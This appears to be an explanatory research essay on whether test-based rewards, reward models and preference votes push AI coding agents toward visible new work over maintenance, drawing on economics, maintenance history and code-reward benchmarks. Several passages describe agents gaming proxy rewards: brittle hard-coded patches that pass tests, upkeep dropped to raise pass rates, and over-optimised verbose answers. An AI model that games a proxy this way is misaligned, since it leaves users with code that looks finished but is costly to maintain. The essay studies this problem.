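# Do training incentives bias AI agents toward visible new work over upkeep?

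## The question, and how coding agents are trained and scored

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits the files in a software project, runs commands, and returns a patch, a set of changes to the code. Developers train and rank these agents largely with automatic tests, small programs that run the patched code and check its results.

Suppose an online shop charges Norwegian customers the wrong sales tax because its programmers wrote the rate into five files and later updated only four. One agent types the correct rate into the fifth file. Another moves the rate into a single table and makes all five files read it from there. Both versions now charge the right tax, so they pass the same tests and the agents get the same score. But when the rate next changes, somebody will have to find and change five numbers in the first version and only one in the second. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu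 and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which a brittle hard-coded fix and clean, extensible code pass the same tests, and calls the difference in maintainability "simply invisible" under this kind of scoring.

Historians and sociologists of technology have argued that people credit new things and overlook the work of maintaining old ones. The signals used to train and rank AI agents may repeat that pattern. If they do, agents will get better at producing visible, countable results and will neglect work whose benefit comes months later.

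### Upkeep and new work

Upkeep is work that keeps an existing system usable: repairing, updating, testing, documenting, simplifying and removing. New work is work whose result is something that was not there before, such as a feature or an application. Software engineers mostly say "maintenance" for the first, and they usually divide it into four kinds, which the same online shop can illustrate:

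- Corrective maintenance repairs a fault that someone has found, such as the wrong Norwegian tax.
- Adaptive maintenance keeps software usable when its surroundings change. The shop's payment provider alters its interface, and the checkout code has to follow.
- Perfective maintenance improves software that already works. A programmer speeds up a slow search page, or rewrites documentation that confused people.
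- Preventive maintenance removes a fault before it does harm, for example an order counter that would overflow at the millionth order.

Sources divide these kinds differently. Bernstein's university lecture slides, *The Maintenance of Software Products*, classify new features as perfective maintenance. The final draft of the current international standard (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2021) puts them in a fifth type, "additive" maintenance, which is new work in the sense defined above even though it is done on an existing system. These definitions affect what maintenance statistics include. IEEE's overview *Software maintenance* puts maintenance at 60 to 80 percent of a system's total cost, but its definition includes new capabilities that users ask for after release, so the share for upkeep alone must be smaller.

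Definitions of "preventive" vary just as much. In the draft standard, it means correcting hidden faults before they show up in the running system. George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* defines it as changing a program to improve its future maintainability, which is how easily programmers can later change the code without breaking it. A common way to do that is refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. As a term for the whole subject, "preventive upkeep" covers both meanings and refers to any upkeep that comes before a failure, while corrective upkeep repairs a known fault.

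A bug fix is therefore already upkeep, and both agents in the tax example did this corrective kind. Only the second also did some preventive upkeep, for which it got no credit. A note in the draft standard separates reactive maintenance (corrective and adaptive) from proactive maintenance (preventive, perfective and additive), which is a more useful distinction here than features against fixes. Reactive work starts from an event, such as a complaint or a changed interface, and a programmer can often write a test that reproduces the event. Preventive upkeep has no such starting event and, unlike a feature, adds nothing new to the screen.

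### Four sources of pressure on an agent

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing and code. Developers then turn it into an assistant or an agent through further stages, known as post-training.

One family of methods starts from preference data, which records which of two outputs a person or a model judged better. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outlines the basic procedure. Annotators see a question with two answers from the model and choose one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a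 lead of one point means about a 73 percent chance. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that such a reward is at best a proxy for the real goal and that training can over-optimise it. The method's weakness for upkeep is that annotators compare two pieces of code before anyone has had to change either, and a quality they don't notice cannot directly affect the scores.

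Test-based reward doesn't need an annotator. The agent gets a task in a real or synthetic project and submits a patch, and the training system runs a set of hidden tests to determine the reward. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the all-or-nothing version, in which the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, a "standard recipe" for software agents. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete post-training recipe from Amazon whose coding-agent stage uses this rule, with no judge of quality and no credit for intermediate steps.

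The tests are of two kinds. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has made the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should continue to, so they catch regressions, which are changes that break something that worked before. Test-based reward therefore protects one important part of upkeep, because an agent that breaks a tested function gets no reward. But a pure refactoring changes no behaviour, so no test of behaviour can fail before it and pass after it, and a task format that requires a fail-to-pass test excludes such work.

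The tie between the two tax patches matters more because of how training uses the reward. In a common method, the agent attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, the hard-coded one and the tidy one. The average reward is 0.25, both passing attempts score 0.75 above it, and training pushes the model toward both equally. If all eight pass, none scores above the average. Chang and colleagues discard such groups because they provide no training signal, although the eight patches may differ greatly in how easily a programmer could build on them.

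Rewarding agents more for preserving existing behavior can bias them toward doing nothing instead of toward new work. Xu and colleagues examined a reward equal to the share of tests passed, and found that pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests in most tasks. If a task has 95 pass-to-pass tests and 5 fail-to-pass tests, an agent that submits the project unchanged earns 0.95, while one that fixes the fault but breaks six old tests earns 0.94. They argue that this imbalance discourages agents from making changes, and in their experiments, training on the raw share of passed tests collapsed.

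Some rewards for code do not depend on tests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used another language model to judge repairs for the many tasks that had no working environment to run them in. *CodeMidas* (2026) lists systems that score a patch by its similarity to the human solution or against a rubric, a checklist written for the particular codebase. Such rewards could in principle favour maintainability. However, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that most approaches optimise only part of what people want from software, which includes security, efficiency and readability as well as correctness. For fixing reported issues, the survey recommends keeping test results as the main reward wherever tests exist and using learned preferences only as a supplement.

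Benchmarks are the third source of pressure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as SWE-bench, which takes real issues from open-source projects and scores patches with tests. A benchmark can influence a model even if it isn't used in training. Chang and colleagues, for example, carried forward the version of their model from one coding stage that scored highest on a programming benchmark. Developers also choose training tasks that resemble the tests they expect buyers and rivals to use to compare them. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) calls benchmarks "a primary driver of agent development" for this reason.

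Users supply the fourth. On Arena, a public website, people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site uses their votes to rank the models, and developers can reuse them as preference data. A coding product can also log whether a user keeps an edit, undoes it or asks again. Reactions like these are easy to collect in large numbers, and they come from people doing real tasks. They arrive within minutes, long before anyone learns how much work the edit will take to maintain.

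### Four claims in one question

"Do training incentives bias agents toward new work?" bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The coverage claim is that training and test signals contain few upkeep tasks. It can mostly be checked by sorting the tasks in training sets and benchmarks by kind and comparing the shares with those in real projects. The broadest version of the claim is already doubtful, because agents are routinely trained to fix reported issues, which Masud and colleagues correctly class as code maintenance. A narrower version, about preventive upkeep, is more plausible but still needs a baseline. George Mason University repeats the textbook shares of 50 percent perfective, 25 percent adaptive, 21 percent corrective and 4 percent preventive, but warns that they rest on studies from the early 1980s and probably no longer hold.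 If preventive work really took up so little of programmers' time, a benchmark with 4 percent preventive tasks would match existing practice, including any neglect of upkeep.

Even a benchmark with many upkeep tasks could measure upkeep poorly. The measurement claim is that the signals don't distinguish good upkeep from bad. The direct test is to compare patches that all pass but differ in maintainability, and see whether the tests, reward models or voters score the more maintainable ones higher. Equal scores would support the claim, and higher scores for the less maintainable patches would support it more strongly. The claim would fail if high scores today reliably predicted that later changes would be easy and safe.

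The behaviour claim is that agents do too little upkeep unless someone tells them to do it. Two possible yardsticks for "too little" are how much upkeep human programmers do in the same project and how much technical debt agents leave behind, meaning the future work created by a change that meets today's need. The claim would be false if agents working without special instructions refactored, tested and tidied as much as people do, and later changes to their code went no worse than changes to code written by people.

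An agent may neglect upkeep because it lacks the ability, for instance if it cannot follow how a change in one file affects forty others. It may also be able to do the work but not do it until somebody asks. Researchers can test which explanation fits by giving the same agent the same task twice, once with the plain request and once with an explicit instruction to leave the code easier to change. A large improvement suggests that the agent could do the work but wasn't in the habit of it, which a better prompt might partly fix. If nothing improves, the agent more likely lacks the ability, though the instruction may also have been too vague. An agent can also be right to leave upkeep alone. A user who asks for a one-line fix may not want to review a restructured module, and maintainers, who are responsible for what goes into a project, have good reason to refuse a pull request (a proposed change)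 that strays far from its stated purpose.

The hardest claim to establish is the causal one, that the training signals produce the behaviour. Other possible causes include the public code from which the model first learned, the wording of users' requests and a lack of ability. The best evidence would come from an experiment that trained two copies of one model in the same way except for the reward, then compared the upkeep they did. If the copies behaved alike, or if the habit existed before any reward training, the claim would be much weaker. Comparisons between finished products provide much less convincing evidence. Chen and colleagues found that models from some companies did relatively better when the scoring favoured long-term results, and that models from the same company tended to resemble each other. They conjecture that differences in training explain this.

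There is little doubt that rewards can create habits of roughly the suspected kind. When Chang and colleagues trained their model to follow instructions, they first rewarded optional content as well as required content, using about ten criteria for each request. The model began writing long, redundant answers that touched on as many criteria as possible. When they rewarded only required content, its answers grew shorter during training. This result comes from prose answers and is weak evidence about code, but it makes the causal claim reasonable to test.

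### Why the evidence comes from software

The four claims are not specific to programming, since an agent that manages a company's records or revises its manuals could neglect upkeep in the same way. But nearly all the research is about code, partly because most agents and agent tests are too. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, onto the occupations of the US labour market. They found the tasks heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6 percent of US employment. They estimate that 88 percent of management work is digital, but management accounted for 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples. They attribute the imbalance largely to programming tasks being easy to specify and check.

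Software also suits this question because researchers can rerun the same program and public projects keep a dated record of every change. Researchers can therefore go back to a patch and find out what happened to the code afterwards. Few other kinds of work leave such a record. Results from software may therefore understate the problem elsewhere, because a records office, for example, has no pass-to-pass tests to show that last year's files are still in order.

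## Why people and organisations undervalue upkeep

People were complaining that new things are celebrated and upkeep is taken for granted decades before coding agents existed. In *Manifesto for Maintenance Art 1969!*, the artist Mierle Laderman Ukeles (1969) divided human activity into development and maintenance, and asked of every revolution "who's going to pick up the garbage on Monday morning?" She described development as exciting and maintenance as boring work that takes all the time and has "lousy status", with minimum wages for maintenance jobs and no pay for housewives. She proposed an exhibition in which she would live in a museum with her husband and baby, and wax the floors and cook for visitors as art. She pointed out that conceptual art was presented as pure change but relied almost entirely on maintenance processes.

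Scholars have since offered several explanations for the low status of upkeep, and each would apply to an AI agent in a different way. People don't notice successful upkeep because nothing happens. Its benefits come months or years after the work. They go to many people, often excluding whoever did the work, so nobody gets much credit. New things also bring prestige whether or not they are useful.

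### Work that people notice when it fails

Infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks, and Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist who studied information systems, treated this as one of its defining properties. Few people think about a water main until the street floods. Graham and Thrift, in *Out of Order*, start from the philosopher Martin Heidegger's observation that someone using a working tool attends to the task and hardly notices the tool. They call repair and maintenance a "missing link" in social theory and argue that studying failures can show what this work contributes. Jackson (2013), in *Rethinking Repair*, turns this into a method he calls "broken world thinking". He studies information technology by starting from erosion, breakdown and decay, rather than from the novelty and progress that other scholars start from.

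Prevention is hard to credit, even for an attentive observer. Suppose regular inspection and small repairs halve a bridge's yearly risk of closure, from 2 percent to 1 percent. After ten years, the neglected bridge still has an 82 percent chance of never having closed, against 90 percent for the maintained one. Someone who sees that a single bridge has stayed open therefore learns almost nothing about whether it was maintained. To credit the inspectors properly, a manager would have to compare many bridges or estimate how many closures would have happened without them.

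Star and Anselm Strauss extended the argument from equipment to people in a 1999 article, *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*. An employer may notice the clean house and overlook the domestic worker. Nurses are visible on a ward, yet much of their work is treated as background to medical care. Managers may also rely on numerical indicators instead of looking at the workers or the work, and so miss whatever the indicators leave out. Star and Strauss did not think greater visibility always helped workers, because a detailed list of nurses' tasks can win them recognition but can also help a manager monitor them more closely.

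Upkeep is more visible in some societies than in others, depending on how they organise it. Jérôme Denis and David Pontille, sociologists who study the care of things, give examples in Discard Studies' *Beyond breakdown* (2017). In rich countries, cars contain so much electronics that only well-equipped specialists can maintain them, and most drivers take no part. In many countries of the global South, second-hand cars last a long time because people repair them continually. Where people expect things to decay, upkeep is a shared concern and anyone may join in the repairs. Flow's *Media Fixes* (2013) points to similar fieldwork by Jackson and his collaborators on the repair of information technology in rural Namibia. Neglect of upkeep is therefore common but not universal, so it is risky to assume that any new kind of worker will repeat it.

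### Prestige and missing statistics

The historian David Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* that accounts of technology concentrate on inventions and neglect the things people actually use. In *Technology and Its Discontents*, a strategy+business interview about the book, he says historians of the Second World War have written a great deal about the atom bomb and very little about horses, although Hitler's army used more of them to invade Russia than Napoleon's had. Shapin's review of the book, *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, describes Edgerton's case against the V-2 rocket, which cost Germany about $500 million. By Edgerton's estimate, all the V-2s together had less destructive power than a single British air raid on a city.

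These examples show attachment to old technology, which is only indirect evidence about upkeep, since an army can depend on horses and still take good care of them. What people count and reward is more direct evidence. McGrattan and Schmitz (1999), in *Maintenance and Repair*, noted that most models of the whole economy ignore the repair of equipment and buildings. Once a firm in such a model has bought a machine, it typically makes no more decisions about it. Canada, unusually, asked firms about maintenance costs for many years. The historians of technology Russell and Vinsel, in *Make Maintainers*, used that survey to put maintenance at between 11 and 21 percent of GDP, compared with about 2 percent for research and development in rich countries today. Economists who have used the same survey report a much lower average, about 6.3 percent for 1956 to 1993, but even that is about three times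 the share for research and development.

Russell and Vinsel value innovation but distinguish it from "innovation-speak", the public talk that treats novelty as good in itself. Their earlier essay, *Hail the maintainers*, argued that innovation is only a small part of technology. Its subtitle, quoted in Scientific American's *What's So Great about Innovation?*, is "Capitalism excels at innovation but is failing at maintenance". In *Make Maintainers*, they cite a study in which over 70 percent of engineers worked on maintaining or overseeing existing systems. Yet engineering degrees tend to end with a project to build something new, such as a robot or an electric car. The highest awards of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and of the US National Academy of Engineering also go mostly to inventions.

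This is good evidence that upkeep gets too little praise, but much weaker evidence that it gets too little money. Russell and Vinsel themselves report that about 70 percent of software budgets go to maintenance and 8 percent to new design. Some of that 70 percent may pay for new features, but the rest is still substantial. Their 2020 book, *The Innovation Delusion*, argues, more narrowly and persuasively, that owners put off preventive work. For roads and similar infrastructure, Russell and Vinsel favour a "fix it first" policy of repairing what exists before building more.

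### How skipped upkeep turns into firefighting

A company can spend heavily on maintenance and still neglect the preventive kind. When the chemical company Du Pont compared itself with the best firms in its industry in 1991, it was spending 10 to 30 percent more than they were on maintenance per dollar of plant value. Its mechanics were busy repairing breakdowns, and its plants were running 10 to 15 percent less of the time.

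Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how firms get into this position. They studied why programmes to improve production rarely last, even when the methods work. Over a decade they carried out more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil, using interviews, observation and company records, and built simulation models of what they saw. "Improvement" in their study covers more than upkeep, including training and new procedures, but preventive maintenance and documentation are central to it.

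In their model, output equals the hours people spend producing multiplied by the capability of the process, meaning how much it yields per hour. Maintenance and training slowly build up capability, while wear keeps reducing it.

Repenning and Sterman describe a cycle they call the capability trap. When output falls short of what managers want, they press employees to produce more. Employees first give up breaks and stay late. When they have no more hours to find, they take time from maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once, because the machines have not yet deteriorated. Later the machines begin to fail, each hour of work produces less, and the shortfall returns. Managers press harder, and employees have even less time for upkeep.

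An invented example shows why skipping upkeep looks attractive. A team works 40 hours a week, 32 on production and 8 on upkeep, and makes 10 units per hour of production, or 320 a week. Under pressure it drops the upkeep, and the process then loses 5 percent of its capability each week. Output jumps to 400 units in the first week, then falls to 380, 361, 343 and 326. It doesn't drop below the original 320 until the sixth week, when it is about 310. If the team now goes back to 8 hours of upkeep, output immediately drops to about 248 units and takes time to recover. A manager who judges by the current week's output would therefore cut upkeep and later refuse to restore it.

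Repenning and Sterman found that managers often drew the wrong lesson from experience. In their example, a manager needs six more hours of production per person each week and pressures workers to deliver them. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and take the other four from improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that the workers had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. When the lost improvement work reduces output months later, the manager doesn't see the connection and blames the workers again.

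The way firms give credit makes the trap worse. In one company, engineers were supposed to save designs and software in a shared library for reuse. An engineer who skipped this finished her own project sooner but made more work for colleagues she might never meet. Firms also promoted people who rescued failing projects, and one project leader told the researchers that he had risen this way. The study's title comes from an engineer at a car company, who said that nobody ever gets credit for preventing problems. MIT Sloan reports that Repenning, who wrote a 2025 book with Donald Kieffer on how organisations fall into firefighting, makes the same point about safety.

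Some plants overcame this neglect after Du Pont turned the model into a role-playing game, in which employees ran a plant and saw costs rise before they fell. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at the plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months of the programme, but the average time between pump failures later increased from 12 months to 58. The game probably does not explain the whole difference, because plants did not join the programme at random and the threat of closure at Lima may have changed how people worked there. Still, these cases show that preventive work could bring large benefits to firms that had neglected it, although it made results worse at first.

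### Paying for two tasks when only one has a measure

Even without delay or confusion, a worker paid by results will drop upkeep if the pay formula leaves it out. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) derived this result for an employee with more than one task in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They had machine maintenance in mind from the start. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces but badly treated machines.

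Take a programmer who spends t1 hours on features and t2 hours on upkeep. The employer cannot see the hours, only two measures, x1 and x2, each equal to the hours plus random error. Pay is

a1·x1 + a2·x2 + b

where a1 and a2 are the rates for the two measures and b is a fixed wage. The programmer's effort has a personal cost, C(t1 + t2), which depends only on the total. An hour of upkeep is exactly as tiring as an hour of features.

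On average, the programmer gains a1·t1 + a2·t2 + b − C(t1 + t2), apart from an allowance for risk that does not depend on the hours. If a1 is larger than a2, moving one hour from upkeep to features raises pay by a1 − a2 and leaves the total hours, and so the cost, unchanged. The programmer therefore keeps moving hours until none are left for upkeep. If a2 is larger, features get no hours. Both tasks can get effort only if a1 = a2, because the programmer works on each task until its rate equals the marginal cost of effort, C′(t1 + t2), which is the same for both.

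If the employer has no usable measure of upkeep, a2 is zero, because paying for pure noise would add risk to the wage and encourage nothing. Any positive rate for features then drives upkeep to zero, however accurately the employer can count features. To get both tasks done, the employer has to set a1 to zero as well and pay a fixed wage. This works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus and don't mind how that work is split between the tasks, so they follow the employer's wishes.

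To put numbers on this, let the programmer be happy to work 20 hours a week, with a personal cost of (T − 20)²/2 dollars for a total of T hours. Let the project be worth 40 × √(t1 × t2) dollars to the employer, so that features without any upkeep are worthless. Ignoring risk, three pay schemes give these results:

| Pay scheme | Hours on features | Hours on upkeep | Value of project | Cost of effort | Net gain |
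|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, hours split evenly on request | 10 | 10 | $400 | $0 | $400 |
| $10 an hour for features only | 30 | 0 | $0 | $50 | −$50 |
| $10 an hour for both, hours split evenly on request | 15 | 15 | $600 | $50 | $550 |

The bonus for features makes the programmer work ten more hours but destroys the project's value. Being able to measure upkeep would be worth $150 a week to the two of them, which is the difference between the third scheme and the first.

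The result depends on assumptions that may not hold. If 30 hours of features with no upkeep were still worth $500, the features-only bonus would yield $450 and beat the fixed wage. Effort on one task may also make the other easier, as when a programmer who has just studied a file to add a feature can tidy it with little extra effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this strengthens the case for rewarding the measured task.

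Some evidence from business fits the model. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus tied to sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees own the long-term value of the restaurant, so they will protect it even when they have strong reasons to sell more today. A salaried manager with the same sales incentive might let the restaurant run down. They also show that an employer can do better by giving the easily measured tasks to one person on strong incentives and the others to someone on a steadier wage.

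### When upkeep is the wrong choice

Some systems should not be kept going. Maintaining a polluting power station helps it pollute for longer, and a government database that wrongly denies people benefits does more harm the more reliably it runs. Upkeep of a harmless system can also be wasted if the system is soon retired. A refactoring that takes ten hours and saves half an hour on every later change needs twenty changes to save as much time as it took. If the owners switch the program off after five, the programmer has lost a net seven and a half hours. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker who owns a machine may also use it too cautiously or spend too much time maintaining it.

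Upkeep includes removing things. A programmer who deletes a feature that nobody uses is looking after the rest of the program, and people who maintain a system often know best which parts are no longer useful. Whether to keep the whole system is a separate question for its owners and the people it affects.

Favouring new work is also a poor way to bring about change. In the strategy+business interview, Edgerton says that many enthusiasts for innovation want to keep the world much as it is. His example is global warming, where people call for investment in technologies that might help in ten or twenty years and so avoid steps they could take now. He also insists that he does not think the new is unimportant. This rules out the simple remedy of rewarding upkeep by volume, because the value of upkeep depends on how long the thing will stay in use and on whether it should.

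Another objection is that the line between upkeep and innovation is blurred. According to its abstract, *Rethinking Repair* argues that maintenance and repair are themselves "unheralded sites of creativity and innovation". Edgerton notes that the transistor came out of a laboratory with long experience of semiconductors already in use. Reviewing *The Innovation Delusion* in *Science*, Dov Greenbaum and Mark Gerstein remarked that some of its heroes could pass for innovators. This overlap makes it harder to measure how much of each kind of work people do. New tests for an old program, for example, could reasonably count as either. But the problem of credit remains, because even an ingenious repair that prevents a failure is hard to see and its benefits come late.

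*Innovative Maintenance, Maintaining Innovation*, a response to Russell and Vinsel's essay, argues that there is no reason to expect central planners to allocate maintenance better than markets. That may be right, but private firms can also misjudge maintenance badly. Workers at the Lima refinery had known for eight years how to stop the wasteful burning of butane. When a team finally fixed the problem, the work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Competition did help correct such mistakes, since Du Pont discovered its problem by comparing itself with rivals.

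### Does the argument carry over to AI agents?

A trained model does not get tired and has no career, so explanations based on effort or ambition cannot apply to it directly. But it has a limited number of steps for each task, and training reinforces behaviour that earned a reward, even if the model has no notion of its own interest.

An AI agent can face the same pressure against upkeep as the programmer in the multitask model, with a limit on steps taking the place of the programmer's dislike of effort. Suppose an agent has 50 steps for a hard task, and each step spent on the requested change adds 1.25 percentage points to its chance of passing the tests. It passes 62.5 percent of the time if it spends all 50 steps on the change, but only 50 percent of the time if it spends 10 of them tidying the code. Attempts that include tidying therefore earn less test-based reward on average, and training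 makes them rarer.

On an easy task, where 30 steps are enough to be sure of passing, the agent cannot raise its reward by using the other 20. It is then in the same position as the programmer on a fixed wage, and habits from earlier training or an instruction from the user can decide whether it tidies up. But if developers penalise long attempts, or if tidying might break a test, the agent earns more by stopping early. If this argument is right, rewards will discourage upkeep most on tasks that strain the agent's limits, and asking for upkeep will work best when the agent has steps to spare.

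The economists' remedy is for an employer to pay a fixed wage and rely on people's willingness to do a decent job. This is of little use in training a model, which would learn nothing from getting the same reward for every attempt. Developers can instead weaken the reward for passing tests and depend more on what the model learned elsewhere, or they can find a way to measure upkeep, for instance through later tasks on the same code.

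Delay is a worse problem for an agent trained on single tasks than for a factory manager. A manager who skips maintenance may still be there when the machines break, and may work out why. In single-task training, the project is reset before the next attempt, so the agent never has to deal with the effects of its shortcuts. The managers Repenning and Sterman studied got late and misleading feedback about their shortcuts, but this agent gets none. It also cannot fall into the capability trap during such training, because the trap requires a project that persists. Projects do persist in real use, where an agent may have to extend code that it or another agent wrote in a hurry.

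Developers who keep building on whichever version of a model scores highest on a benchmark are roughly like firms that promote employees who fix emergencies. Selecting models this way could encourage upkeep as easily as discourage it, depending on what the benchmark contains.

Prestige is the least certain part of the comparison. Automatic tests don't give extra credit for novelty, so a model's preference for new work would have to come from people. It could come from the text and code used in pretraining, or from annotators and users who prefer an impressive new feature to a tidy file.

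## What preference votes and reward models see in code

If AI agents pick up people's taste for new things, they may well get it from preference data. Reward models learn from people's votes, so how much they reward upkeep depends on what people ask for and what they look at before voting.

### Votes on what appears on the screen

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where people compare two programs by running them. A user types a request, and two anonymous models each write a program. The site waits until both programs have run and then shows the results side by side, so a faster model gains no advantage. The user can click through the programs, edit the code and ask for changes before voting for one program, a tie or "both bad". Over five months, people at more than 500 IP addresses held 14,123 conversations with ten models. Zhuo and colleagues dropped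 conversations with only one exchange and those in which no code ran, leaving 4,731 votes.

Older voting sites had people judge code by reading it, but people often misjudge whether code is correct unless they run it. Zhuo and colleagues give the example of two photo gallery programs that both look reasonable as text, though only one produces a working grid of pictures. Running the programs makes votes a better guide to whether the code works, but it also draws voters' attention from the code to the screen.

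Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 language models to predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then with the programs' output, including screenshots. Thirteen did better with the output. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, went from 56.7 to 62.3 percent correct overall, where guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33 percent. On diagrams, where the picture is nearly the whole product, it went from 55.0 to 71.8 percent. This is some evidence that what appeared on screen influenced the votes, although even the best model failed to predict about a third of them.

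Users also spent little time testing the programs. Of 5,557 recorded sessions with interactive programs, 72 percent lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5 percent lasted more than two minutes. In 30 seconds, a user can check whether a button works but can't judge how hard the program will be to change later.

What did people ask for? Zhuo and colleagues sorted the conversations into six topics by the user's first request:

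| Topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Web design | 36.1% |
| Problem solving, such as algorithms | 22.8% |
| Game development | 16.0% |
| Scientific computing | 13.9% |
| Creative coding, such as visual art | 8.0% |
| Diagrams | 3.1% |

None of these topics is upkeep, but the requests may still include some, because the topics describe the subject of a request and not the kind of work. A user who pasted in a broken web page and asked for a repair would count under web design. Follow-up requests are a better clue. Zhuo and colleagues read through the conversations and noticed that most users asked for extra features in the later turns. One user requested an event planner, checked that the form accepted a date and a name, and then complained that the page looked boring and asked for emojis and exciting colours.

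The site's standing instructions to the models ruled out several kinds of upkeep. Each program had to fit in a single file, and the models had to rewrite the whole program whenever anything needed changing. They could not edit the files that list a project's dependencies, the outside packages it uses. A model could still fix a bug or simplify a function inside the one file, but it had no larger project in which to update an old package or tidy a module that other parts rely on. The coverage claim, that the signals contain few upkeep tasks, therefore looks right for this collection of votes, though an exact figure would require labeling the requests by kind of work.

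A voter who wants an animated rose for an evening doesn't need maintainable code and can sensibly choose the prettier rose. These votes become a problem if developers use them to train or choose a model that will work on code people keep for years.

### The maintainability votes

Besides making an overall choice, BigCodeArena voters could optionally say which program was better on maintainability, correctness, efficiency, explainability and interface design. The published model rankings and the reward model test that Zhuo and colleagues built from the votes use only the overall choice.

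The optional votes could directly test the measurement claim, that the signals fail to register good or bad upkeep. The test is how often the program a voter called more maintainable also won the overall vote. A rate near 50 percent would mean that maintainability hardly counted. A high rate would be hard to interpret, because a voter who likes one program may tick every box in its favour.

The overall votes seem careful. Two programmers with more than five years' experience voted on 470 of the conversations without seeing the original result, and one agreed with it in 80.4 percent of cases, the other in 86.0 percent. However, they also judged by running the programs and trying them out, for at most ten minutes. Their agreement therefore shows that different people reach similar verdicts this way, but not whether those verdicts take account of maintainability.

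Human votes are slow to collect, so Zhuo and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares programs written for 600 typical requests. Their instructions to this judge list the most important factors for each kind of task: look and ease of use for web pages, "creativity and novelty" for creative coding, and correctness and efficiency for problem solving. Maintainability is not listed for any task. The instructions also forbid the judge from considering whether a program comes with tests, and add that "dependencies do not matter".

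A model gets no credit in this ranking for tests or a short list of dependencies, though both help make a program easier to maintain. There are sensible reasons for both rules, since a few easy tests can make a weak program look careful, and a package missing from the test environment is not the model's fault. Zhuo and colleagues wrote separate instructions for predicting the human votes, which mention maintainability and readability but put complete implementation of the requested features first.

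A reward model trained on such votes might still learn something about maintainability, because its input includes the code, even though voters mostly looked at the screen. If tidy programs crash less often, they will win more votes, and the reward model may learn to score tidiness higher. Researchers can measure how far this indirect learning goes.

### Treating merged changes as votes

Maintainers can judge upkeep better than visitors to a website can. When they merge a change, they in effect prefer the new version of the code to the old one, and they have to maintain the result. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) uses merged changes to build preference data that includes maintainability.

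For their benchmark, Paul and colleagues searched the public archives of GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, for commits (saved changes) that altered a single file. They used classifiers to pick out commits that served one of five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. They kept changes that belonged to merged pull requests in reasonably active projects, that nobody had later undone, and that several language models all labeled as having one clear purpose. A model then wrote a request that each change could have answered. Each pair consists of the file before and after the change, and a reward model gets the pair right if it scores the later version higher.

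With further pairs from existing datasets, the benchmark contains about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages. Paul and colleagues tested more than 50 reward models on it. They also trained their own, called Themis-RM, on more than 350,000 pairs. The training commits were older than those in the benchmark and came from different projects. The table shows the percentage of pairs that some of the models got right. Random guessing would get 50 percent right. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

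| Reward model | Size (billions of parameters) | Functional correctness | Readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM | 32 | 74% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Reward | 70 | 89% | 66% |
| CodeScaler | 8 | 87% | 73% |
| Athene-RM | 70 | 88% | 75% |
| Themis-RM | 0.6 | 77% | 79% |
| Themis-RM | 8 | 92% | 86% |
| Themis-RM | 32 | 94% | 88% |

Nemotron was the best existing model on correctness, yet it chose the less maintainable version in about one pair out of three. An agent trained on its scores would often get a higher reward for the less maintainable code. AceCodeRM, which specialises in code, did no better than chance on maintainability. Athene-RM, the best existing model on maintainability, was right three times out of four. Paul and colleagues' conclusion that current reward models are largely unusable for anything beyond correctness is therefore too harsh for maintainability.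 The measurement claim holds for these reward models as a matter of degree, because they do detect maintainability, but much less reliably than correctness.

Paul and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different data. When they gave it only pairs about correctness, it reached 90 percent on correctness and 62 percent on maintainability, so a reward model learns only a little about maintainability from correctness alone. With all five kinds of pairs, it reached 92 and 86 percent, so learning to judge maintainability did not make it worse at judging correctness.

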